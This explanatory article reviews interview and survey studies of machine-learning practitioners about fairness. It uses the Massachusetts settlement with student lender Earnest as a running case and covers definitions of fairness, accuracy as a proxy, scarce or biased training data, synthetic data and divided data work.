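# Challenges practitioners report in building fair machine-learning systems

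## What makes a machine-learning system unfair, and who has been asked about building fair ones?

Machine-learning software works out its rules from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use it to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and tax agencies to choose which returns to audit. Fairness in machine learning is the field that studies how such systems treat different groups of people. It grew rapidly during the 2010s, after journalists and researchers showed that some widely used products worked worse for certain groups or repeated discrimination present in the records they had learned from. In most of the early work, researchers proposed mathematical definitions of fairness and algorithms to satisfy them. From 2018, a smaller number of researchers began to publish what practitioners had told them about their work. A practitioner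 is anyone on a team that designs, builds, tests or manages a machine-learning product, including product managers and designers as well as engineers.

Unfairness in machine learning usually concerns a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or policy forbids discrimination. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use an earlier distinction between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system's decisions deprive people of opportunities, money or resources. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, and need not involve a decision about anybody. Their example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when somebody searches for African American names. The search engine causes representational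 harm by repeating a stereotype about everyone with such a name, and allocative harm as well if the advertisements lead a lender to turn people away.

### One lending model, from goal to release

Earnest Operations, an American company that makes and refinances private student loans, is a useful example of where unequal treatment can enter a system, because a state investigation put much of the company's internal practice on record. The Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the company on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The details come from the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the document that closed the case. They are allegations, which Earnest denies and settled without admitting.

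Lenders can't measure creditworthiness directly, so they have to predict something measurable instead, such as the probability that an applicant will miss a payment, an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). The choice of what to predict can make a model unfair. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) considers an employer who wants "good" sales staff and, because personability is hard to measure, uses predicted sales figures. If sales figures are higher for one sex, the model will favour that sex, even where another definition of a good employee would have served the business equally well with a smaller gap. Sales may also be harder to predict for some groups, in which case the model will make more mistakes about them.

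Passi and Barocas also retell the case of universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs before enrolling. A university could give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, or split the money to attract four richer students who pay the rest of their tuition, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. Such a model could make correct predictions about every applicant and still move aid towards the wealthy, since that was its purpose. Passi and Barocas spent six months doing fieldwork with a corporate data-science team, including on a car-loan project. They concluded that people negotiate the definition of the problem as they go along and seldom bring ethical considerations into it explicitly.

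After setting a goal, the team gathers training data, the examples from which the model learns, and picks the features, the facts about each applicant that the model may consider. Earnest's model for refinancing loans began as a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by people. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often borrowers from a given college default on their loans. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because other people who had attended the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points this way. A variable like this can make a model's decisions differ by race even when race is not one of its features. US lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule disadvantages a protected group without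 adequate justification, and disparate treatment when someone bases a decision on the protected attribute itself.

Lenders also cannot observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Under the settlement, Earnest must keep the repayment history of each loan that it approved and the applicant accepted. Refused applicants have no such history, so if the model is wrong about a group that it mostly rejects, the lender cannot find the mistake in its own records. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a sample that perfectly mirrors the population contains few examples from a group making up 5% of it, and that the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

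Each training example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. Suresh and Guttag use two invented engineers to show why bad labels are harder to fix than a shortage of data. One engineer's smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and its performance on women improves when she adds more pictures of them. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates women lower as job candidates, but it doesn't help. His labels are scores given by human assessors, so the added examples of women reflect the same prejudice.

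Earnest's model for new student loans may have had this defect. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company designed it at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Underwriters, the staff who assess applications, had considerable discretion in those decisions. An underwriter could, for instance, improve the terms for someone who worked at a leading law firm, and staff discussed particular underwriters' biases in internal messages. A model that takes such decisions as its labels learns to imitate the underwriters, whether or not they were right about who would repay. Passi and Barocas point out that teams normally test a model on examples whose labels come from the same process, so the model is rewarded for matching biased labels and the usual scores don't reveal the bias.

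Training adjusts a model to make its average error over all the examples as small as possible, and mistakes about a small group have little effect on that average. Problems also arise when one model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things. Suresh and Guttag give the example of medicine, where men and women with similar underlying conditions often show them differently, so a single rule may fit some patients badly.

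Testing should catch part of this if the team looks at each group separately. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the model predicts correctly for 855 of the 900 and 70 of the 100. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but it is 95% accurate for majority borrowers and only 70% accurate for minority borrowers. Researchers call this group-by-group measurement disaggregated evaluation. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

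Such a test is hard to interpret because groups can differ in their base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. If 10% of one group and 20% of another default, an accurate model will flag a larger share of the second group, and measuring accuracy can't settle whether that is fair. A team also knows the base rate only through its labels. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018), a modeller in a justice ministry said that the ministry wanted to predict offending but its data recorded convictions. If courts convict people of one race more readily, the measured base rate for that race is too high, and the data don't show by how much.

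Fairness work continues after release, because a model in use is one part of a longer procedure. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not hold at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application and without considering their ability to repay. Until 2018, its underwriters could override the model on approval and price, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. An evaluation of the model alone would have missed both the green-card rule and the overrides. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Earnest agreed to stop using the immigration rule and the Cohort Default Rate, among other changes.

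Decisions based on a model also shape the data for the next model. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system for predicting where human trafficking would occur. After a tip-off, investigators had looked into car washes, which they had rarely examined before. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

### Whom the researchers asked

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) searched for earlier work on what practitioners need and found one study, by Veale and colleagues. There are now about a dozen. In *Navigating Fairness*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) asked engineers and data scientists what they understood by a fair system and what stood in the way of one. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (December 2025)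 asked how teams turn a worry about fairness into a written requirement. They also compared ten earlier studies, which had between 16 and 35 interviewees where the number is known. Veale's public-sector work also has a smaller successor, *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, based on 11 interviews about who decides what at each stage of a system's life.

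The four larger studies drew on rather different people.

| Study | Interviews | Who they were | Where they worked | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veale and colleagues | 27, in late 2016 | Public servants and contractors who built models or ran projects | Five countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states; not the US | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Holstein and colleagues | 35, plus a survey of 267 people | Engineers, product managers, designers, data scientists and others | 25 teams at 10 major companies | 30 minutes for the first six, then 40 to 60 |
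| Pant and colleagues | 22 | Technical staff only | 13 in Australia, 3 in Nepal, 1 each in six other countries | 40 to 45 minutes |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 | Engineers, researchers, data scientists and a few managers | Projects in 23 countries, mostly in teams of 4 to 12 | 26 to 60 minutes |

How the researchers found these people affects what we can conclude from their answers. Veale and colleagues had no reliable register of government projects, so they used freedom-of-information requests, news databases and personal referrals. They aimed for variety across tax, policing, justice and child protection, not a representative sample. Holstein and colleagues wrote to contacts at more than 30 companies and approached teams whose products had been reported in the news as unfair. They concede that this may have given them unusually motivated interviewees, and suggest reading their results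 as the barriers people face even when they want to make a product fairer. That seems right, and it means the study provides little evidence about teams that do not care about fairness.

Pant and colleagues recruited three volunteers by advertising on LinkedIn and Twitter, and another 19 in a second round that offered a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars. They interviewed only people who had come across a fairness case in their own work, so the sample is well informed but cannot be used to estimate how many practitioners ever come across one. Boufaied and colleagues, in a later study, left fairness out of their recruitment messages. Every one of Pant's interviewees named at least one strategy for keeping a system fair, whereas 11 of the 26 participants in the later study reported no technique for doing so. The difference in recruitment is the most likely explanation, but it is not certain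 because the two teams did not ask identical questions.

All four used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but leaves room to follow up. Holstein and colleagues asked people to recall a moment when their team had discovered a fairness problem, then to imagine an oracle that could have answered any question at that moment. This was meant to reveal needs that no tool yet met. Veale and colleagues asked whether anything surprising had happened with a system, and people described failures that nobody had thought of as ethical problems.

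The word "fair" caused difficulty. Pant and colleagues deliberately did not define it, while Boufaied and colleagues explained it to anyone who seemed lost. One of these was a researcher who had said that a model on a covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. His answers became fuller after the explanation, but they also partly reflected the interviewers' idea of fairness.

### From a remark to a finding

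Researchers turn interviews into a list of challenges by attaching short tags, called codes, to what people said and then grouping the codes. One data scientist told Pant and colleagues that under a confidentiality policy "you will not have access to most of your data points". The researchers gave such complaints codes like "access to limited data" and "lack of data access", then compared the codes and merged these into a concept, "gaining access to datasets". They grouped that concept with three others, on the gap between ideal and real conditions, flaws in the data, and policies and regulations, in a category called "process-related challenges". They formed categories for resources and teams in the same way. The researchers developed the scheme from the first 13 interviews and kept its concepts in mind when coding the remaining nine.

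The researchers chose the names and boundaries of their themes. In Pant's scheme, "gaining access to datasets" belongs to process and "obtaining required datasets" to resources, so a practitioner's complaint about having too little data might fall under either. This makes counts of themes imprecise. Boufaied and colleagues report in one tally that 11 of their 26 interviewees used ordinary performance scores as a stand-in for a fairness measure, but give 16 in another tally of the same theme. They reviewed one another's codes and settled differences in meetings, which is normal for their method. They did not calculate how often two coders agreed, a common check in such research, so readers have no figure for how repeatable the coding is.

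### How far the evidence reaches

A theme from 22 interviews shows that a problem exists and, when people describe it well, how it comes about, but it is poor evidence of how common the problem is. Fourteen of Pant's 22 interviewees said they had trouble obtaining the datasets they needed. Even if those 22 were a random sample of all practitioners, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The sample was not random, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests.

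It is even harder to interpret what people did not mention. Only three of the 22 practitioners mentioned lacking hardware or other technology. Because the question was open, the other 19 may have had all the equipment they wanted or may have been thinking about something else. Rare problems can also be missed entirely. If a difficulty affects one practitioner in twenty, about a third of random samples of 22 would include nobody affected by it.

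Interviewers often justify a small sample by saturation, the point after which further interviews yield nothing new. Boufaied and colleagues report reaching saturation on techniques for promoting fairness by their twelfth interview. But their twenty-sixth and last interview produced a new code for the challenges of applying fairness, about AI-generated images, so their list of challenges is probably incomplete.

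Surveys are better for measuring frequency, which is partly why Holstein and colleagues ran one. Of the 287 people who began it, 267 completed at least one section beyond the questions about their background. People saw some questions only if their earlier answers made them relevant, so many of the survey's percentages describe a subset of respondents. For example, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of that group had tried collecting more training data. That is about 41 people, or some 15% of all respondents. The 267 were also not a random sample, because the researchers recruited through their contacts, social media and online forums.

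Practitioners also have reasons to put themselves in a good light. Most people know the approved answer on fairness, and Boufaied and colleagues acknowledge that some interviewees may have overstated what they do. Fear of exposure is another reason. Many of Holstein's contacts declined to take part because they worried that their company's name would reach the press. Those who agreed could review their quotations before publication, so the published remarks are ones they were content to see in print. Veale and colleagues did not record their interviews, because public bodies often forbid recording and officials are more guarded when recorded. They probably got franker answers that way, but they had to rely on one interviewer's notes.

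Even an honest answer may describe a company's rule rather than what its employees do. Earnest had a policy that its compliance officer should receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending standards. An interviewer who asked about safeguards might well have heard about this policy, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that no employee ever sent a certification.

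## What do practitioners mean by a fair system?

Practitioners do not agree on what a fair system is, and the challenges a team faces depend partly on what it is trying to build. Pant and colleagues asked 22 engineers and data scientists whether they knew the term "fair AI/ML" and, if so, what they would consider fair. Ten described a system without bias, and thirteen named a quality the system should have, such as accuracy. One data scientist did both.

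### Free of bias, or good in some other way

Some practitioners defined fairness in terms of bias, and their answers were short. One data scientist said that a fair model is "not skewed and not biased". An engineer asked only for "very less bias", because he doubted that any model could be free of it. These answers are incomplete, since calling a model biased requires a standard to compare it with, and neither man named one. The order of the questions may also have prompted them to mention bias. Pant and colleagues began with several questions about bias (whether it existed in practice, what had caused it, and whether the team had released the system anyway) before asking about fairness.

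Of the thirteen who named a quality, five said accuracy. Four wanted the system to be transparent or explainable, so that people can see why it produced a given output. A research scientist wanted it to be reproducible, "something that can be tested and checked". One data scientist mentioned a good amount of data. Another, the one who appears in both groups, mentioned proper algorithms that help a team treat groups fairly.

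Most of this differs from the official definitions. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, for instance, ask that systems not cause "unfair discrimination", and Pant and colleagues point out that governments and companies usually list transparency as a separate principle. The separation makes sense, because seeing the reasons for a refusal helps an applicant object but doesn't make those reasons fair. Earnest's hand-built refinancing scorecard was about as explainable as a model can be, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that it put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

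The boundary between fairness and other principles is partly a matter of convention, though. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training sessions in which people examine a project and match each concern to one of seven requirements drawn up by a European Commission expert group. Participants in early sessions found the matching difficult, and Prégent and Grinbaum accept that a concern about profiling employees could belong under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending on the system and on who is judging.

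Boufaied and colleagues got a different spread of answers from their 26 interviewees. Twelve defined fairness by the quality of the data and the results, ten by the model's behaviour, and four as an ethical matter. Some of these definitions did not involve people. One researcher wanted a model to work equally well in all regions whatever the weather, and another wrote a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic consistently "across all road types". For these two, "fair" seems to have meant roughly "reliable under all conditions". A research and development specialist said he was hearing of fairness for the first time.

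What people count as unfair can also vary between countries. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, discusses a 2023 comparison of Chinese and American practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, whereas the Chinese were more hopeful and saw it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions.

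Pant and colleagues also asked what happens when a system is unfair. Eleven of the 22 practitioners mentioned financial loss to the organisation and ten said users would get a flawed product. Only four mentioned distress or discrimination. Many of these practitioners apparently think of an unfair system as a defective one, which helps explain why so many turn to the usual measures of quality.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for fairness

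Some practitioners equated fairness with accuracy. One engineer in Pant's study said that a fair model "should be 100% accurate", and eight of the 22 said they checked for inaccuracy with standard evaluation scores to ensure fairness. In the later study, 11 of 26 measured fairness with ordinary performance scores, by the main tally, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. Only three used a fairness metric, which compares a system's behaviour across groups or between similar individuals. The researcher who set an 80% mark for the covid-19 model also said that "fairness is when data is accurate".

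An overall score can hide poor results for a small group, as the lender's test on 1,000 borrowers showed, and an 80% mark does not protect such a group. If a model is right about 864 of the 900 people in group A (96%) and 60 of the 100 in group B (60%), its overall accuracy is 92.4%. If it were wrong about everyone in group B, its overall accuracy would still be 86.4%, above the 80% mark.

Overall accuracy can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. A second model might be right about 93% of group A and 85% of group B. It would make 15 mistakes about group B, compared with the first model's 40, but 63 about group A, compared with 36. Its overall accuracy would be 92.2%, lower than the first model's, so a team that ranks models by overall accuracy would keep the first one.

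The smaller a group is, the less a high overall score protects it. If overall accuracy is *a* and a group makes up a share *s* of the people tested, the group's own accuracy can be as low as 1 − (1 − *a*)/*s* if all the mistakes fall on that group. To guarantee a group 90% accuracy, a model needs 99% overall accuracy if the group is a tenth of the population, and 99.9% if it is a hundredth. Other scores have the same problem if a team calculates them only for the whole population. A professor in Boufaied's sample measured the gap in false alarms between groups, which is a real fairness metric, but in another context he treated the F1-score as one. The F1-score doesn't take groups into account. It combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases that it catches.

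The engineer who asked for 100% accuracy had a point, because a perfectly accurate model would make no mistakes about any group. Real models do make mistakes, so fairness depends on who is harmed by them.

The practitioners' view is better when they measure accuracy separately for each group, because this reveals whether a system works badly for one of them, which is one of the most common forms of unfairness. A data scientist in finance told Boufaied and colleagues that his team looked at detailed scores to avoid treating people "with different accuracy" by gender or age. An engineer in Ecuador described a recognition model built on American data that kept making mistakes about Black people in her country. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) found the same idea in *From Awareness to Action*, a survey of 73 researchers in the Netherlands who apply machine learning to public health.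 One respondent defined fairness as "Ensuring models do not underperform for minority groups." In cases like these, unfairness is also a quality problem, and the same repair, such as gathering more examples from the neglected group, may fix both. Treating unfairness as a quality problem also puts it in terms that a company already measures.

Defining fairness as equal accuracy across groups has several problems. A model can be equally accurate for two groups but make very different mistakes in each. For example, a lender's model might be right about 90 of every 100 people in both groups, but its ten mistakes could be loans to people who then default in one group and refusals of people who would have repaid in the other. Choosing a measure that captures this difference is also hard.

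Accuracy is also measured against labels that may be biased. A model trained on prejudiced assessors' scores can be 100% accurate for both women and men and still reject well-qualified women, because the test labels reflect the same prejudice. Accurate predictions can serve an unfair purpose too. For example, the universities' forecasts of how much each applicant would pay were accurate, but using them would have shifted scholarships towards the rich.

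### Does the definition change what people do?

People who define fairness differently probably meet different obstacles and try different remedies. Someone who thinks that accuracy above 80% is enough has no reason to look at groups, and so will not run into the difficulty of finding out who belongs to them. Some of Boufaied's interviews fit this pattern. A developer who called fairness "more of an ethical term", which he could not quantify, reported no technique for promoting it and no measure except accuracy. A machine-learning engineer who wanted a model to stay fair without its sensitive features said that his team had removed city and gender, and that the model was fairer as a result. That remedy follows from his definition, but it can fail when other variables carry the same information. The influence could also run the other way, since people whose employers never ask them to measure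 fairness may come to think that it can't be measured.

Pant and colleagues looked for a pattern across their whole sample and mostly found none. They list which participants gave each answer, so readers can compare the two groups. The data scientist who gave both definitions counts in both columns.

| What they mentioned | Defined fairness as absence of bias (10) | Defined it by a desirable quality (13) |
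|---|---|---|
| Trouble obtaining the datasets they needed | 7 | 8 |
| Trouble detecting or correcting bias in data | 6 | 3 |
| Trouble understanding bias or fairness | 6 | 5 |
| Balancing the data as a remedy | 9 | 9 |
| Checking for inaccuracy as a remedy | 3 | 5 |

The widest gap is in the second row. It makes sense that people who think of fairness as the absence of bias would talk about the difficulty of finding bias, but the evidence for a link is weak. Without the man who belongs to both groups, the comparison is 5 of 9 against 2 of 12, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if definitions had no influence. Only two of the five who defined fairness as accuracy named checking for inaccuracy as a remedy, while all five named balancing the data, which is also not what one might predict.

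Pant and colleagues suggest that people in the "absence of bias" group have a broader grasp of the consequences, because only they mentioned harm to practitioners themselves, such as lost confidence. But only two people mentioned this, and two people picked at random from the 22 would both come from that group about one time in five, so this is very weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

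Boufaied and colleagues compared answers by role, seniority and region and found no meaningful differences. They conclude that fairness practice is immature across the industry. That may be true, but a sample of 26 people from 23 countries and four levels of seniority could reveal only the largest differences. A better test would be to give similar teams different definitions of fairness and watch what they build. Experiments are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues counted 106 interview studies and two controlled experiments among the 161 papers they reviewed.

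### What practitioners know, and where they learn it

Ten of the 22 practitioners Pant and colleagues interviewed said they had trouble understanding bias or fairness. The researchers group the causes into a lack of domain knowledge, a lack of a common approach among practitioners, and a lack of awareness. One data scientist, who worked mostly with sensor readings, thought he had a less clear view of bias than people who work with language. Another interviewee said people think and approach problems differently. An engineer said he was not "intellectual enough" to define fairness and that his definition might differ from other people's.

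A course could help the first of these men. The engineer's difficulty is different, because people who know the subject well also disagree about what is fair, and he had noticed this. Ten people reported a gap in their knowledge, but more probably have one, since a person needs to know something about fairness to notice what is missing. Three of the five who defined fairness as accuracy, including the one who wanted 100%, did not report a gap.

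Work from 2025 and 2026 still shows the gap. Altamirano and colleagues ran their Dutch survey between February and August 2025. Of the 73 respondents, 79% reported little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness, and about 70% had had little or no opportunity to learn about it. Most of those who kept up with the subject relied on academic articles, networks and conferences, while 37% did not keep up with it. Nobody cited training inside their own organisation. Respondents worked mainly at universities, hospitals and government bodies, with only one from the private sector. Altamirano and colleagues present the percentages as patterns in their sample, not as estimates for all such researchers. They sorted the respondents' definitions of fairness into themes such as equal treatment and outcomes, but had no theme for overall accuracy, so we cannot tell from the survey how many held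 that view.

Industry practitioners seem to have become more aware of fairness. According to Deng and colleagues, many developers in studies published between 2019 and 2022 had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work before the researchers asked them, but people in more recent studies can usually explain why it matters. Some of the better evidence comes from 2023 interviews with 26 practitioners whom a researcher had first interviewed in 2020. These practitioners saw a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to such work often lack the expertise or training for it. That count covers privacy, safety and other topics as well as fairness, and includes papers only up to August 2025.

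Boufaied and colleagues recommend workshops for all new staff, repeated periodically, on the difference between fairness and accuracy. Their interviews suggest that confusion between the two is easy to reduce, since the covid-19 researcher gave better answers after a short definition and one example. Applying the idea is harder. In a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, which Prégent and Grinbaum summarise, respondents had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. They wanted to practise on realistic, complicated cases with concrete tools.

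## Why does training data cause so much trouble?

Practitioners disagree about what fairness is, but most of them say that data make it hard to achieve. In interviews by Pant and colleagues, 19 of 22 practitioners named at least one difficulty with data. Fourteen had trouble obtaining datasets, and others could not get permission to use data or could not find the bias in the data they had. Data were still a problem in the December 2025 study by Boufaied and colleagues, where 12 of 26 interviewees named data as an obstacle to identifying and applying fairness, and ten named the quality or representativeness of data as an obstacle to checking fairness. Several people appear in both counts.

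Training data can be bad in very different ways, and collecting more of it fixes only some of them. Even so, this was the usual remedy among the few teams in the survey by Holstein and colleagues that had tried to fix a fairness problem. About 65% of all respondents said their teams had some control over collecting and selecting data. Of those, 58% said their teams considered fairness while doing so, or about 38% of everyone surveyed. Academic researchers at the time mostly treated the dataset as fixed and adjusted the algorithm, so they largely ignored an option that many teams had.

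### Too few examples of a group

A model's estimates are unreliable when they come from only a few people. Suppose half of a group's borrowers with a certain credit record default. A lender with 100 such borrowers in its data will usually measure a default rate between 40% and 60%. With 400, it will usually measure between 45% and 55%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many people.

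Boufaied's interviewees described several such shortages. The engineer in Ecuador, whose recognition model made mistakes about Black people, said her company had too few pictures of women and of people with dark skin, so it set up its own team to create and label data. A data scientist in the same country had so few customers with incomes above 10 million dollars that he set them aside as outliers. Few people will worry about unfairness to the very rich, but the same routine step would remove any small group with unusual values, without anyone deciding to exclude it.

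A shortage can be much worse than a group's overall share of the data suggests. An engineer working on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that a model needs examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score these students fairly, and that such essays were very rare in the data the engineer's colleagues collected. Suppose a group writes 10% of essays, and 2% of its essays score high, compared with 10% of other students' essays. A random sample of 10,000 essays would include about 1,000 from the group, of which only about 20 score high, and about 900 high-scoring essays from other students. Nearly every essay containing the group's typical turns of phrase would then have a low score, so a model could reduce its average error by treating those phrases as a sign of weak writing.

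To get 200 high-scoring essays from the group by random collection, the team would have to score 100,000 essays, which would cost $300,000 at an invented price of $3 each. It can't pick out the high-scoring essays beforehand, because it has to pay someone to score them first. The engineer therefore wanted guidance on which schools to collect from. If the group wrote 40% of the essays at certain schools, and 5% of the group's essays there scored high, collecting 10,000 essays from those schools would yield the 200. But these schools may teach differently from others, and the model would learn only what the group's good writing looks like there.

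Teams also struggle to estimate how many more examples they need. A product manager for an image-captioning system told Holstein and colleagues that the process was "just hope and trial and error", guided by the developers' experience. A developer on the same team said first estimates were often wrong and that an answer could take two weeks. Two-thirds of survey respondents said help with such estimates would be very or extremely useful.

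The estimate is difficult because a team rarely knows how much of the error comes from the shortage. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 members of a group is wrong about 20% of the group, and any error due to the shortage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the shortage causes all of the error, 4,000 examples will reduce it to 10%. If 15 of the 20 percentage points come from something else, such as faulty labels, 4,000 examples will reduce it only to 17.5%, and no number of examples will bring it below 15%. The team could test this by retraining on 250 of the 1,000 examples, which would give an error of 40% in the first case and 25% in the second. But it would need enough other members of the group to measure the error, and a small group may not have them.

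This uncertainty helps explain why practitioners disagree about when to collect more data. The captioning product manager's team normally began by collecting data, while a developer on another captioning team called it a last resort because of the cost. Teams can sometimes fix a problem without collecting more. The first team's captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses, which the team traced to imbalances in its training data. The team replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which made the captions less informative but stopped the stereotype.

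Some of Holstein's interviewees had other concerns about collecting data. An engineer working on gesture recognition was not sure that a team could ethically single people out by personal characteristics, even to make a product work better for them. A manager in speech recognition, whose data came from people using the product, wanted ways to encourage use among groups that rarely used it, but people have little reason to use a product that works badly for them.

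### Labels that repeat somebody's judgement

Collecting more essays would not help if the scores were unfair. The essay-scoring team hired people to score essays against a detailed rubric, but a designer on the team suspected that irrelevant factors influenced the scorers. In the invented example, if the scorers had marked down half of the group's good essays, 40 essays would have deserved a high score, though only 20 received one. The team could not tell from the data whether good essays were rare or scorers had failed to recognise them.

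Her colleague, the engineer, proposed a test in which the team would rewrite an essay in another group's style without changing its content, then slip both versions into the scorers' pile. If the two versions received different scores on average, the scorers would be reacting to style. The rewriting tool was hypothetical in 2019, and a rewrite that accidentally weakened the argument would spoil the comparison. The proposal is still good because it can expose prejudice in labels without anyone needing to know the "true" score.

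Labels can also be one-sided when nobody is prejudiced, because people reasonably disagree. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets meant to be fair. Teams commonly ask several people to label each item and keep the most popular answer. One interviewee warned that this majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Suppose one person in five finds a joke offensive. If a team asks three people picked at random, the majority will call the joke offensive about 10% of the time. If it asks five, the figure falls to about 6%. Adding labellers usually improves quality, but here it makes the minority's view rarer in the data. If the people who find the joke offensive mostly belong to the group it is about, the model will learn to judge the joke as people outside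 that group do.

Cleaning the data can cause similar losses. Another curator said that filters meant to keep only well-written text also removed African American and Hispanic American vernacular. Such filters can remove examples from groups that may already have too few.

Some teams now use models to check labels because there are too many for people to check. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems, and the questions were about data quality in general, not fairness. One engineer's team trains a first model on its labelled data, runs the model over all of it and re-examines the items where the model's answer is furthest from the label. This finds many mislabelled items, but Gopinath and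 colleagues point out that the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it misses errors that those labels share.

This limitation probably matters more for fairness than for ordinary errors. Scattered mistakes stand out because they break the pattern in the other labels, but a consistent prejudice is itself a pattern. If scorers always mark down essays in a certain dialect, the model will learn to predict low scores for that dialect. Its predictions will then match the biased labels, so it won't flag them. It may even flag the occasional fair score as a mistake.

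### Data that do not match real use

Seven of Pant's 22 interviewees had trouble with gaps between their training data and the real world. For example, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, describe models that were trained to detect eye disease on clean images and then failed in clinics when the images had small specks of dust. Such a failure becomes unfair if some people face the unfamiliar conditions more often than others, for instance if dusty equipment is more common in clinics that serve poorer patients.

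Even careful balancing can create a mismatch between the training data and the people a model will serve. A researcher in Vietnam told Boufaied and colleagues that his health dataset contained more patients than healthy people. A model trained on it without correction would tend to overestimate illness among the general public. Most of Pant's interviewees named balancing the data as a remedy for unfairness, but one of Zhao's curators asked whether balanced data were the right goal, since the world where a model will be used is not balanced. That depends on what the team balances. Adding examples from a small group gives the model more to learn from, but changing the proportion of sick and healthy people changes the base rate it learns.

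Synthetic data, which software generates, may ease shortages and reduce costs, but they can also mislead a model. An engineer in Japan told Pant and colleagues that this happened on a project involving photos of people. His team added synthetic photos that did not match real ones, and the model learned to tell the two apart. He did not say how this affected the results, but an invented example shows the danger. Suppose a team wants its smile detector to work better for women and adds 300 synthetic photos of smiling women. If these share a faint flaw, such as unusually smooth skin, the model can learn to treat the flaw as a sign of smiling. It will score well on the training data but be no better at recognising real women's smiles, because real photos lack the flaw.

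Synthetic examples can also add less information than the same number of real ones. One of Gopinath's interviewees explained that when software generates examples from a few real ones, the new points cluster around those few. Suppose a hospital has ten scans from patients of one ethnic group, all with advanced disease, and generates 1,000 more from them. The larger dataset would still contain nothing about early disease in that group. A curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed also objected that synthetic examples leave the underlying distribution unchanged.

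Synthetic data can be the better choice. Another of Gopinath's interviewees trusted synthetic depth measurements more than outdoor ones, because outdoor sensors were unreliable while the software had the exact depth of every object it drew. His team knew the right answers and needed a lot of examples. But fairness problems often involve groups the team knows too little about, and software trained on the same few examples cannot supply the missing information.

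### Data that other people control

Many practitioners build models from data they did not gather. A research scientist told Pant and colleagues that other teams sometimes collect the data and "we don't know what they actually provide to us". An engineer in this position can't tell whether a group missing from the data is also rare in the population. The essay-scoring engineer wanted data collectors to explain their sampling to model developers, and 52% of the survey respondents who were asked about tools for such communication said the tools would be very or extremely useful. The collectors may have no sampling policy to explain. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues, "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

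The work is also spread over many people. According to Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, it can require data collectors, labellers and developers, and often involves database, legal and licensing teams. In 2026, Gopinath and colleagues also found the work divided among teams. Each team looked after its own data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

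Outside suppliers make it even harder to find out where labels came from. Zhao's curators said companies that provide labellers may refuse to say who the labellers are or where they live. A curator may therefore be unable to check whether everyone labelling photos of the world's buildings grew up in the same country.

Sambasivan and colleagues argued that the root of the problem was that the field undervalued data work. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the US and four African countries who applied machine learning to problems such as cancer detection, landslides and suicide prevention. They called a data problem that compounds and does damage later, as the clean eye images did, a "data cascade". Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one, and 24 had experienced two or more in a single project. They concluded that most cascades were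 avoidable, and that they often arose because teams treated model-building as the important work and data as a chore.

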